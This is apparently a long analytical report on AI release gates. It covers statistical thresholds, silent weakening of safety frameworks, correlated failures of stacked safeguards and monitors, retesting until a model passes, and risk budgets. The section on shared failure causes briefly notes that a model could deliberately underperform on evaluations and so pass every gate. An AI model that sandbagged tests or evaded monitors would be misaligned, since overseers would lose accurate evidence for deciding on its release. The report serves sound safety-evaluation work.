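AGO has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". Certain failures, including leaked personal data, exposed secrets and missing required documents, always block, even if someone has set that check to "observe only". For other failures, staff decide beforehand whether each one blocks, goes to review or is only recorded. A single blocked case blocks the whole version, and a single case with missing evidence is enough to require manual review.

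A separate statistical check estimates the probability that a new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old version's. The gate blocks the new version if that probability is 80% or higher. In the stricter of two settings, the version goes to a person if the probability is at least 40% but below 80%.

The AGO researchers simulated this check with invented data in which the new version was truly five points worse, unchanged or five points better. They ran 1,000 comparisons for each combination of test size and scenario. They also tried a simple rule that promotes any version whose observed pass rate is no more than three points below the old one's. The results below are for the stricter setting.

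| True change | Test cases | Simple rule promotes | AGO promotes | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| Five points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| None | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| Five points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Even with 200 cases, AGO promoted more than a fifth of the worse systems, mostly because of noise. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two runs of that size by almost four points, so a real drop of five is hard to detect. With 20 cases, AGO also blocked or sent to review nearly half of the unchanged systems.

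AGO's advantage over the simple rule depended on one setting, the percentage at which manual review began. When that was 50% instead of 40%, AGO promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse systems, depending on the test size, which was sometimes no better than the simple rule. The simulation did not include the failures that always block promotion, so the complete gate might do better when a worse system has one of them.

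EnterpriseVal sets two thresholds for each measure. A system must meet the outer threshold for any use and the inner threshold for wide use without extra controls. A system between the two can go ahead with conditions, such as closer review or a narrower scope, and its owners must commit to a date for reaching the inner threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar structure in British nuclear regulation, which treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

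Reviewers compare each threshold with the pessimistic end of the confidence interval instead of the observed score. In the bank pilot, one measure was the share of credit-policy requirements that a checking step caught. A score had to exceed 75% to clear the outer threshold and 80% to clear the inner one. Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80%, so it would be conditional if reviewers used the observed score.

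But nobody recorded the sample size. If the 80% came from 100 items, the 95% interval would run from about 71% to 87%, and the low end would fall below even the outer threshold. With 300 items, the low end would be just above 75%, and the system would be conditional. The method also flags an interval that spans both thresholds as a sign of too little testing. In that case, holding for more evidence is sensible, although the published algorithm would record a rejection alongside the flag.

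Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no sample sizes or intervals and that the graders sometimes knew which system they were grading. The pilot shows that bank staff could write and use such a rule, but because of these limitations it does not show that the resulting decisions were right.

### Choosing the threshold

A precise rule is of little use if its threshold is wrong. Maiorano set the thresholds partly from past performance. The assistant had succeeded at roughly 92–95% of tasks in early runs, so a threshold of 80% left room for normal variation. A threshold set this way can catch a system that is getting worse, but it doesn't show that 80% is good enough for the people who use the system.

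Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of threshold for dangerous systems. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation regulators, for example, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing. A capability threshold limits what a model can do before it needs more safeguards. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company under pressure could produce a conveniently low one. Capabilities are easier to measure, but a capability threshold may not keep the risk acceptable.

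Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding on a release. Risk estimates should inform the decision but not determine it. Someone must still make value judgements about how much risk to accept for a given benefit, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to handle uncertainty. They argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to make these judgements.

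*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect the two kinds for cyberattacks. It estimates yearly harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm from each success. By its central estimates, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. A restricted release would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to bring this below $1 billion.

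These numbers are very uncertain. The calculation starts from a global cybercrime estimate of $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), and many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. It also leaves out any help the model would give defenders. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their lowest proposed threshold on a capability test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero.

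They compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as High under the Preparedness Framework, added safeguards and limited some access. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no formal requirement. A developer can still restrict a model without such a requirement.

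The UK AI Security Institute originally reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had three completions in ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues say the figure of six comes from a more recent evaluation. In April the comparison was therefore three against two, which is hardly a difference. Even six against two is not conclusive with so few attempts, because a gap that wide would appear in roughly one comparison in six if the models were equally capable. Both models would cross the proposed threshold on either count.

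Anterola and colleagues want to prevent one lucky attempt from determining the result, so their rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single completion is enough to meet this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.3%. The threshold is defensible because a single completion proves that the model can complete the task, but the interval adds no protection against a lucky attempt.

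A stricter version might require the lower end to exceed 5%. GPT-5.5, at about 2.5%, would then fall below the threshold, and Mythos Preview would be above it with either three or six completions. A 5% threshold would be hard to defend over 2% or 10%, which is one reason Anterola and colleagues prefer zero.

The test conditions are also part of the threshold. Models complete more of the attack when they can process more tokens (small pieces of text), with gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens. A model that crosses the threshold with the larger budget could therefore fall below it with the smaller one. For this reason, the proposed rule fixes the budget at 100 million tokens and requires developers to set the number of attempts before testing.

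### Changing a published threshold

There are good reasons to revise a threshold. Tests stop being useful once models do very well on them. Anterola and colleagues rejected one cybersecurity benchmark because scores had already reached about 93%. Better evidence could also replace assumptions about harm. Even if the threshold stays the same, the standard can change when the test does. Maiorano's 80% threshold became more demanding because the test set grew from 59 cases to 133 and became harder.

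But a developer could also revise a threshold because its next model would otherwise fail. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of frontier safety frameworks from seven developers to see how easily outsiders can follow such changes. Zhu looked for changes to the substance of a commitment, such as its scope, threshold or consequence, and checked whether a reader could learn of each one from the developer's own account of the revision.

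Across the eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of 392 substantive changes were not clearly identifiable. The figure is 30% without the cases where the developer mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. For commitments about when to test and what result crosses a threshold, Zhu gives a 95% interval of 47% to 71% with those cases included.

Excluding new commitments, 75% of changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under the broader definition of "silent", 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Under the narrower definition, the figures were 33% and 30%. The evidence for a tendency to weaken commitments is therefore stronger than the evidence for a tendency to hide the weakening.

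No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and the AI models that checked the work often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. Changes that weren't announced may not have been concealed on purpose.

Some individual revisions are easier to assess. Google DeepMind used to describe one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It later replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates", though it said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Reviewers could have checked a measured speed-up of 1.5 times against the old wording, but under the new wording they would first have to agree on what counts as substantial. xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a test and replaced it with a general requirement that risk be acceptable.

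Meta instead changed the consequence, announcing that its policy for a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The same capability result could now lead to a different decision. Some people would see the change as sensible because safeguards can reduce risk, and others would see it as a weaker promise.

California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that developers should also list every substantive change and its direction. For a pass rule, they could also apply both the old and new versions to the last model they reviewed. If the decision changes, they would have to explain why the new rule is better before the next model's results give them a reason to prefer it.

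## Working out the risk that remains after several gates

A model can pass every gate and still carry more risk than the organisation would accept. Suppose that in the running example the company allows a capability figure of up to 0.25, a safeguard failure rate of up to 0.15 and a monitoring failure rate of up to 0.10. The invented model passes all three gates comfortably, but a model exactly at the three limits would also pass. Its end-to-end risk would be 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.0038, which is nearly twice the overall limit of 0.002.

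The company can fix this by choosing limits whose product stays below 0.002. It is harder to make sure that multiplying the measured figures is valid.

### The chain rule

For three events A, B and C, the chain rule of probability is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In the example, A means that the attempt gains useful capability, B that the safeguards fail, and C that monitoring fails to stop the harm. The rule holds even if these events affect one another, as long as testers measure each rate among the attempts that reached that stage. Testers can use failure rates measured across all misuse attempts only if the events are independent, meaning that none makes the others more or less likely.

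Now suppose that the 0.1 and 0.05 in the example were such general rates. Both are correct, but the attempts that matter look very different:

| Check | Failures among all 1,000 attempts | Failures among attempts that got that far | Failures among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 100 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| Monitoring | 50 (5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 30 of 920 (3.3%) |

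The end-to-end risk is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.02. That is twenty times the original figure of 0.001 and ten times the limit, even though every measured rate still meets its own gate's limit. This pattern is plausible because a skilled attacker is likely to be better at every step. Someone who knows enough to get real help from the model may also know how to make a request look like legitimate work to both a filter and the person reading the alerts.

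If reviewers have only the three general rates, the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 0.05, the smallest of the three. Multiplying the rates gives one value in that range, but the separate test results don't show whether that value is correct.

Testers can estimate the risk that remains after several gates by following the same attempts through every step. They would run the attempts that gained useful capability against the safeguards, instead of a standard set of jailbreak prompts. They would then send every successful bypass to the monitoring staff, mixed in with ordinary traffic, and count how many the staff miss. It also helps to have the monitoring staff judge the attempts that the safeguards stopped, because that shows whether safeguards and monitoring fail on the same cases. Finally, skilled attackers should try to beat the system with every barrier switched on, since they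 may learn from one barrier how to get past the next.

This takes many attempts, because the 59 clean trials needed for a 5% limit on monitoring must all be bypasses. If only 2% of attempts get that far, as the original figures imply, testers would need about 2,950 attempts. Starting from attacks already known to work would save time, but the result would then describe those attacks better than it describes misuse in general.

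### Do separate checks fail on the same cases?

Organisations stack protections because protections that fail independently rarely all fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If failures were independent, ten of the weaker techniques would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, the stack would fail 10% of the time and would be worse than the single technique.

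Real checks fall in between. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested automatic checks on actions proposed by AI agents, including 560 that the checks should have blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of these and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. But when two AI judges each missed 10.5%, together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors.

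A check can also improve without making the stack safer. When Yang added rules to the fixed set, the set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting a referral to a human as a miss), but it caught no more of the actions that a panel of three judges had let through. All these figures come from fixed cases with no attacker adapting to the checks, so they could be too optimistic for a release decision. On the one collection of cases that the rules had not been designed for, they missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked.

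Using judges from different companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers. Among ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.206, so the effective number of independent judges is about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.5. Three judges with higher accuracy, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

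Studies disagree somewhat about whether models from the same developer share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they do, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different developers as among one developer's models. Both found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Shared errors can come from the instructions as well as from the people or models that follow them. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115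 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Release gates often share a cause of failure, because every team may be working from the same threat model. If the threat model omits a route to harm, three separate teams can test carefully and all miss it. The AI model being tested can also be a shared cause. Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations when testers told it to, and a model that did this unprompted might pass every gate that relies on its behaviour in tests.

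Extra checks can still be worthwhile when their errors overlap. Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About two-thirds of the groups had no failures.

### Error rates across three gates

A gate can be treated as an imperfect detector of unsafe systems. Suppose a system must pass three gates, each of which lets through 30% of unsafe systems and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones. If one system in ten is unsafe, then out of 1,000 systems, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe.

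| | Independent errors | Fully coinciding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that pass | 2.7 of 100 (0.3³ = 2.7%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Safe systems stopped | 128 of 900 (1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Safe systems that pass | 772 | 855 |
| Chance that a system which passed is unsafe | 2.7 / 774 = 0.35% | 30 / 885 = 3.4% |

If all three gates make the same errors, the second and third add nothing. If their errors are independent, a false release is much less likely than with one gate, but there are nearly three times as many false holds. An organisation that adds gates should therefore expect to hold more safe systems. If it doesn't end up holding more, the new gates may be repeating the old ones.

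The chain rule also covers cases in between. If the second gate misses 60% of the unsafe systems that got past the first, and the third misses 80% of those that got past both, then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14.4% of unsafe systems pass all three gates. A little under 2% of the systems that pass would be unsafe.

All these percentages depend on what proportion of systems were unsafe before review. If half were, a system that passed would have about a 3% chance of being unsafe with independent errors and a 24% chance with coinciding ones. No organisation knows this proportion for its next model, which may differ from everything it has reviewed. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing review designs than for estimating the risk of a particular release.

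### Testing again until the model passes

If an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing a gate on each try, its chance of passing at least once in four independent tries is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%. If the developer gets four tries at each of the three gates and needs only one pass per gate, 44% of unsafe systems get through all three, compared with 2.7% when each gate allows one try. About 4.6% of the systems that pass are then unsafe, which is a higher share than with a single gate and one try.

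Retests are rarely fully independent. Repeating the same prompts on the same model mostly reproduces the first result, so the chance of a lucky pass rises more slowly than it would with independent tests. If the developer has repaired the model between tests, a pass could mean that the model is safer. But if the repair covers only the prompts that the model failed, the model becomes more likely to pass while behaving much the same on other prompts.

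The simplest remedy is to count every attempt. Suppose an unchanged system fails three independent tests and passes the fourth. Using the error rates above, the estimated chance that the system is unsafe is 3.4% if only the pass is counted, but about 99% if all four results are. An unsafe system produces that sequence 10.3% of the time (0.7³ × 0.3), and a safe one only 0.012% of the time (0.05³ × 0.95). The record should include abandoned runs and discarded versions of the test, and show which results came from a changed model.

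Another remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and make each one harder to pass. To keep the overall chance of missing an unsafe system at 30% over four independent attempts, each test may have no more than about an 8.5% chance of missing it. Reviewers can also set a stopping rule based on precision. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. It relies on Bayesian statistics, which update a starting belief as results arrive, and on the principle that such conclusions stay valid whatever made the tester stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports that one common form of this principle holds only under specific conditions. *Knowing When to Stop* also warns that stopping decisions may be unreliable if the model changes during testing or if testers choose items in response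 to earlier results.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

Always-valid tests control the error rate however often people check the results and whenever they stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains the idea as a game in which a tester bets against the claim that the model is unsafe. The game is fair if the claim is true, so large winnings are evidence that the claim is false.

For example, a tester might bet against the claim that a model fails at least 5% of the time. The tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.042) after every trial without a failure, and multiplies it by 0.2 after every failure. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and if it is higher, the tester loses on average. So if the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. With no failures, the stake reaches 20 after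 73 trials, compared with the 59 trials needed under a fixed plan, and each failure adds about 39 to the number of clean trials needed. In return, the tester can check the results after every trial and stop at any time.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, apply this kind of test to individual outputs. In their experiment, an AI model wrote up to ten programs for each coding task. After each one, the system received the program's score on 30 tests and had to decide whether to release it. Another 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. Releasing the first program that scores high is risky, because a workflow that cannot solve the task gets ten chances to produce a wrong program with a high score.

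Their method has three steps:

1. Before deployment, the developer collects wrong programs that scored well. The experiment used 170 of them, including 24 with perfect scores.
2. Each new score is compared with this collection. The resulting value is (1 + the number of wrong programs that scored at least as high) / (1 + the size of the collection). Even a perfect score gets only 25/171, or about 0.146, because so many wrong programs also had one.
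3. The method turns each value into a betting multiplier and multiplies them together. If the developer wants at most a 10% chance of releasing on a task that the workflow cannot solve, it waits until the total reaches 10.

In one task, the model produced a correct program at the second attempt and kept succeeding. The system released the program at the seventh attempt, when the total reached 13.6. The method released nothing on the 30 tasks that the workflow never solved, and it released a program on 77% of the 148 tasks that the workflow did solve. A rule that released once scores were high and stable made false releases on 23% of the unsolved tasks. However, zero false releases in 30 tasks still leaves a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on the method's false release rate, so the experiment barely confirms the 10% target.

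The guarantee also assumes that, on tasks the workflow cannot solve, new scores are no more likely to be high than scores drawn from the collection, even given the earlier attempts. This is a strong assumption, and one of Cho and Sun's own examples puts it in doubt. A workflow kept producing wrong programs that passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. The total grew by about 18.5% with each attempt and had reached 5.5 after ten, when the system gave up. At that rate, it would have passed 10 on the fourteenth attempt, and the system would have released a wrong program. Cho and Sun show that even small departures from the assumption weaken the guarantee as attempts accumulate.

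This method would be difficult to use for whole models. Developers can collect hundreds of wrong programs, but they do not have hundreds of models that looked safe in testing and turned out to be dangerous. They also have no equivalent of the 70 hidden tests that could settle whether a model is safe. And when they retrain a model between reviews, the later evidence is about a different system.

Other always-valid methods are better suited to a gate. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates the average loss of one model that stays fixed while testers draw and label the cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose each case based on earlier results, as human attackers do. These methods can keep an estimated failure rate statistically valid when reviewers check it repeatedly, but reviewers would still have to work out how that rate relates to the risk of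 serious harm.

### When an earlier result still holds

The last gate in a staged review may rely on a capability test that is months old, and the developers may have changed the model, its filters or its instructions since then. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out when a stored result can stand in for a new test. The result must be a pass, must be signed by an authorised tester, and must not have expired. The test's definition, the intended use and everything on the test's list of dependencies (the things that could affect its result) must be unchanged.

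Reusing old results leads to the same decision as running every test again if the list of inputs is complete and the test gives the same result for the same inputs (or the reviewers apply the same statistical rule either way). The list is the weak point. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built an automatic release check and tried nine ways of getting bad evidence past it, such as altered records and results from another deployment. The check stopped eight but missed a changed input that nobody had listed, which no check that looks only at listed inputs could have caught.

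One study measured how often pipelines reuse out-of-date results by replaying 38,083 saved changes from 714 public machine-learning pipelines. The pipelines used Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a stage only when something on the stage's list of dependencies changes. Following these lists avoided 83.4% of stage runs. But in 3.3% of the changes, the tool would have reused at least one result even though the code or settings behind it had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. Out-of-date results were most common in evaluation stages, where they made up 4.9% of reused results, compared with 2.0% in data preparation.

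Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 of these changes by hand and judged that 14 had plausibly altered the result, which suggests that about 1.2% of all changes led to a seriously outdated result. A careful AI developer might do better, because the pipelines include student and personal projects and saved changes are not release candidates. But the analysis could not detect every dependency, and the 3.3% figure excludes changes to the software environment, which would raise it to 13.2%.

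Automatically adding the code that each stage imports reduced the 3.3% to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of runs. Spot checks helped less. Rerunning a random 10% of reused stages, and adding each missing dependency when it was found, removed at most 22% of the outdated reuse.

For an AI release, the list would need to include the model's weights, its standing instructions, the filters, the tools it can use, the test set and the grader. Some of these can change without anyone at the company touching them. Yang requested one version of an AI judge and received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call.

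Changing one step can change the failure rates of later steps, because each rate covers only the attempts that reach that step. In the original running example, 20 attempts in 1,000 beat the safeguards, and monitoring misses one of them. Suppose a new filter stops 15 of the 19 that monitoring would have caught. Five attempts now beat the safeguards and monitoring still misses one, so the risk is still 0.001. Monitoring's failure rate has risen from 0.05 to 0.2, although nobody changed the monitoring. A reviewer who combines the safeguards' new failure rate of 0.025 with monitoring's old rate, and keeps the 0.2 from the stage before the safeguards, would get 0.2 × 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00025, a quarter of the true risk. After any change to an earlier step, testers should therefore measure the later steps again on the attempts that still get through.

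### Setting the total first and dividing it

An organisation can start by setting a limit on total risk, rather than setting a limit at each gate and hoping that the total is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers state the maximum risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. They would then need a way to combine the risks across areas, and Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether traditional methods for this work for frontier AI.

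Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a risk budget for AI systems already in use. They define risk as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The organisation sets a maximum risk for each of three components (the datasets, the hardware and the models), and these add up to the total budget. A system must stay within all three maximums. For example, if each maximum is 2 and the estimated risks are 3, 1 and 1, the sum of 5 is within the total budget of 6, but the first component still needs correcting.

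Banerjee and Raju say the split is a practical device. It does not imply that the components cause harm independently, or that a system's behaviour alone is enough to work out how much each contributes. If a model and a dataset cause harm together, somebody has to decide which budget it counts against.

Dividing the total among routes to harm may be more natural for a release review. Reviewers can add expected harms across routes even when the routes are related, as long as they don't count the same incident twice. They still need the chain rule for barriers along a single route. Suppose a company accepts at most 0.1 expected serious incidents a year. It assigns 0.06 to misuse and 0.03 to the model's own unauthorised actions, and keeps 0.01 for routes nobody has thought of.

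If the company expects 50 serious misuse attempts a year, each may carry a risk of at most 0.06 / 50 = 0.0012. With a capability figure of 0.2 and a safeguard failure rate of 0.1 among capable attempts, monitoring may miss at most 0.0012 / (0.2 × 0.1), or 6%, of the attempts that reach it. The original model meets this limit, with a miss rate of 5%. With the dependent failure rates of 0.4 and 0.25, the same 50 attempts would lead to one expected incident a year, ten times the whole budget. The number of attempts matters as much as any failure rate, so a wider release can exceed the budget even if the model stays the same.

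*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller version of this calculation. It estimates how many people might attack, how often, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage they would do. Experts then judge how AI changes each estimate, using evidence such as benchmark scores, and a simulation carries their uncertainty through to the total. The output is a range of possible risks, so the company must also decide whether the average or a pessimistic figure has to stay within the budget. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, cites researchers who think the main obstacle to progress is that current practice is fragmented across capability benchmarks, safety cases and partial risk estimates.

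A risk budget depends on accurate estimates. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the true component risks generally cannot be observed. Their system infers them from behaviour, and its guarantees depend on those estimates being well calibrated. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, and that such margins are often missing.

Reviewers should fix how the risk budget is divided before they see the results, for the same reason they write a pass rule early. Otherwise, a team that exceeds its share can ask for another team's unused budget or for some of the reserve. A transfer may be justified, but the reserve was meant for risks that nobody has measured, and clean test results are no evidence that those risks are small.

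## Why splitting the same evidence into stages can change the decision

In the running example, the end-to-end risk is 0.001 whether reviewers see that one figure or the three figures that multiply to it, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Economists use the term "reduction" for treating a chain of uncertain stages as equal to the single gamble with the same final probabilities. In experiments, many people don't do this, and their choices can change when someone splits a risk into stages. Most of the evidence comes from students choosing between small sums of money, and splitting does not always push their choices in the same direction.

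### Why the number of stages should not matter

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a decision-maker gives each outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the harm in the running example would be a loss of L. A reviewer who works backwards through the stages gets an expected loss of:

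- 0.05 × L once an attempt has beaten the safeguards
- 0.1 × 0.05L = 0.005L once an attempt has gained useful capability
- 0.2 × 0.005L = 0.001L at the start

A reviewer with a combined report sees a 0.001 chance of losing L, so the expected loss is also 0.001L. Both reviewers release the model if its benefit is worth more than 0.001L and hold it if the benefit is worth less.

The totals agree because the theory uses probabilities only as multipliers, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, notes that expected utility theory requires reduction once it covers two-stage gambles. Reviewers can still be very averse to disasters, but they would then use the same larger L in both reports.

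### The isolation effect

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked students and university faculty to choose between hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. They told 141 people about a two-stage game that had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Before the game started, each person had to choose whether they would get 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000 if they reached the second stage. Of the 141, 78% chose the certain 3,000.

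A group of 95 people chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. These are the two-stage gambles with the probabilities of the stages multiplied, since 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Only 35% chose the 3,000. Expected utility theory allows a person to prefer either gamble, but not to change preference because the same gambles are described in two stages.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people ignore whatever the options have in common and compare what is left. Both options in the game share the first stage, so people ignore it and see a choice between a certain prize and a risky one. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the same pattern with smaller prizes. In a two-stage game, 74% of 85 people preferred a certain $30 in the second stage to an 80% chance of $45. When the stages were combined into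 one overall probability for each prize, 42% of 81 people preferred the $30.

This result does not apply directly to release reviews, because the choices have a different structure. In the game, people faced the first stage whichever option they chose. A company that holds back a model avoids the whole chain, so the earlier stages apply only if it releases the model. Reviewers who ignored those stages at the monitoring gate would estimate a 0.05 chance of harm, fifty times the true risk, and would probably be too cautious. The experiment is closer to a choice between two monitoring systems for the same model, because the capability and safeguard figures are then the same for both.

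### A reversal in the running example

The direction can also go the other way if people respond to probabilities unevenly. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and certain amounts of money. The students tended to act as if small probabilities were larger than they were, and moderate and high ones smaller. For losses, the researchers described this with a weighting function:

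w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision, and δ sets how far the two differ. If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate for losses was 0.69, which gives these weights for the running example:

| | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt gains useful capability | 0.2 | 0.257 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.170 |
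| Monitoring fails to stop the harm | 0.05 | 0.111 |
| Staged report: the three weights multiplied | 0.001 | 0.0049 |
| Combined report: one weight for the whole risk | 0.001 | 0.0084 |

Now suppose that release is worth 0.006L and that value is linear, so a loss twice as large counts twice as much. With the combined report, the harm counts as 0.0084L and the reviewer holds the model. With the staged report, the harm counts as 0.0049L and the reviewer releases it, even though the model and the evidence are the same.

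A reviewer who used the expected loss, 0.001L, would also release. But staged reports are not always better. If each stage had a probability of 0.9, the end-to-end risk would be 0.729, the combined weight about 0.61 and the staged weight about 0.47. If release were worth 0.6L, a reviewer given the staged report would release even though the expected loss, 0.729L, is larger than the benefit.

With this function, splitting a chain in this way always lowers the weight, for any probabilities between 0 and 1 and any δ below 1. Multiplying the stage weights gives the same numerator as weighting the combined risk, but a larger denominator. The direction of the change therefore follows from the formula and the assumption that reviewers weight each stage separately and multiply the results.

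These results come from a model, not from measurements of how AI reviewers behave. Tversky and Kahneman report a reasonably good fit for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and the lowest probability they tested was 0.01. The three stage figures are within the range of good fit, but the combined figure of 0.001 is far below it.

That matters because the formula already fits poorly at 0.01. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a certain loss of $3, which is 1.5% of the amount at stake. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the equivalent certain loss was $14, or 3.5%. The formula gives a weight of about 4% in both cases. If reviewers exaggerated a one-in-a-thousand risk only by the factor of 1.5 from the $200 case, the combined weight would be 0.0015, well below the staged weight of 0.0049. Reviewers would then approve a release worth 0.003L after the combined report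 but hold it after the staged report.

The individual answers were also noisy. When the students valued six of the gambles again on another day, the correlation between their old and new answers averaged only 0.55. A company that reached different decisions in two meetings could easily blame the layout of the report when the same people would have changed their answers anyway.

### When splitting makes a risk look larger

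In the running example, harm occurs only if every barrier fails. A report can also split a risk among several routes, any of which could lead to harm. Suppose the 0.001 is the total probability of two routes that cannot both happen, each with probability 0.0005. The weighting formula gives each route about 0.0052. A reviewer who weights them separately and adds the results gets 0.0105, compared with 0.0084 for the combined figure. If release is worth 0.009L, the reviewer would release based on the combined report but hold based on the split one.

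People also give higher estimates when they have to work out the probability for themselves. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Unpacking a description, by listing what it includes, tends to raise its judged probability. In one study, people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%, although together these cover the same event.

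The effect can also lower the judged risk, because people judge an event less likely when the alternative to it is broken into specific cases. A report that divides "harm occurs" into several detailed scenarios may therefore make reviewers more cautious, while one that lists many ways the safeguards could succeed may reassure them.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied diagrams closer to a safety report. A fault tree organises the things that could go wrong into branches, and theirs showed why a car might fail to start. People judged a cause to be more important when it was presented as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to the whole tree had only a small effect.

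People were much worse at noticing what the tree left out. Those who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems" and about 39% to three branches that included the starting and ignition systems. When the researchers removed those three branches, the share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also missed much of what was gone. This is probably a more serious problem for release reviews than the exact number of branches, because a diagram of known routes to harm could make reviewers forget the unknown ones.

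Unpacking doesn't always shift estimates in the same direction either. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the estimates for an event and its opposite sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes to less, whereas support theory predicts exactly 100%. A company therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a standard amount from every split estimate.

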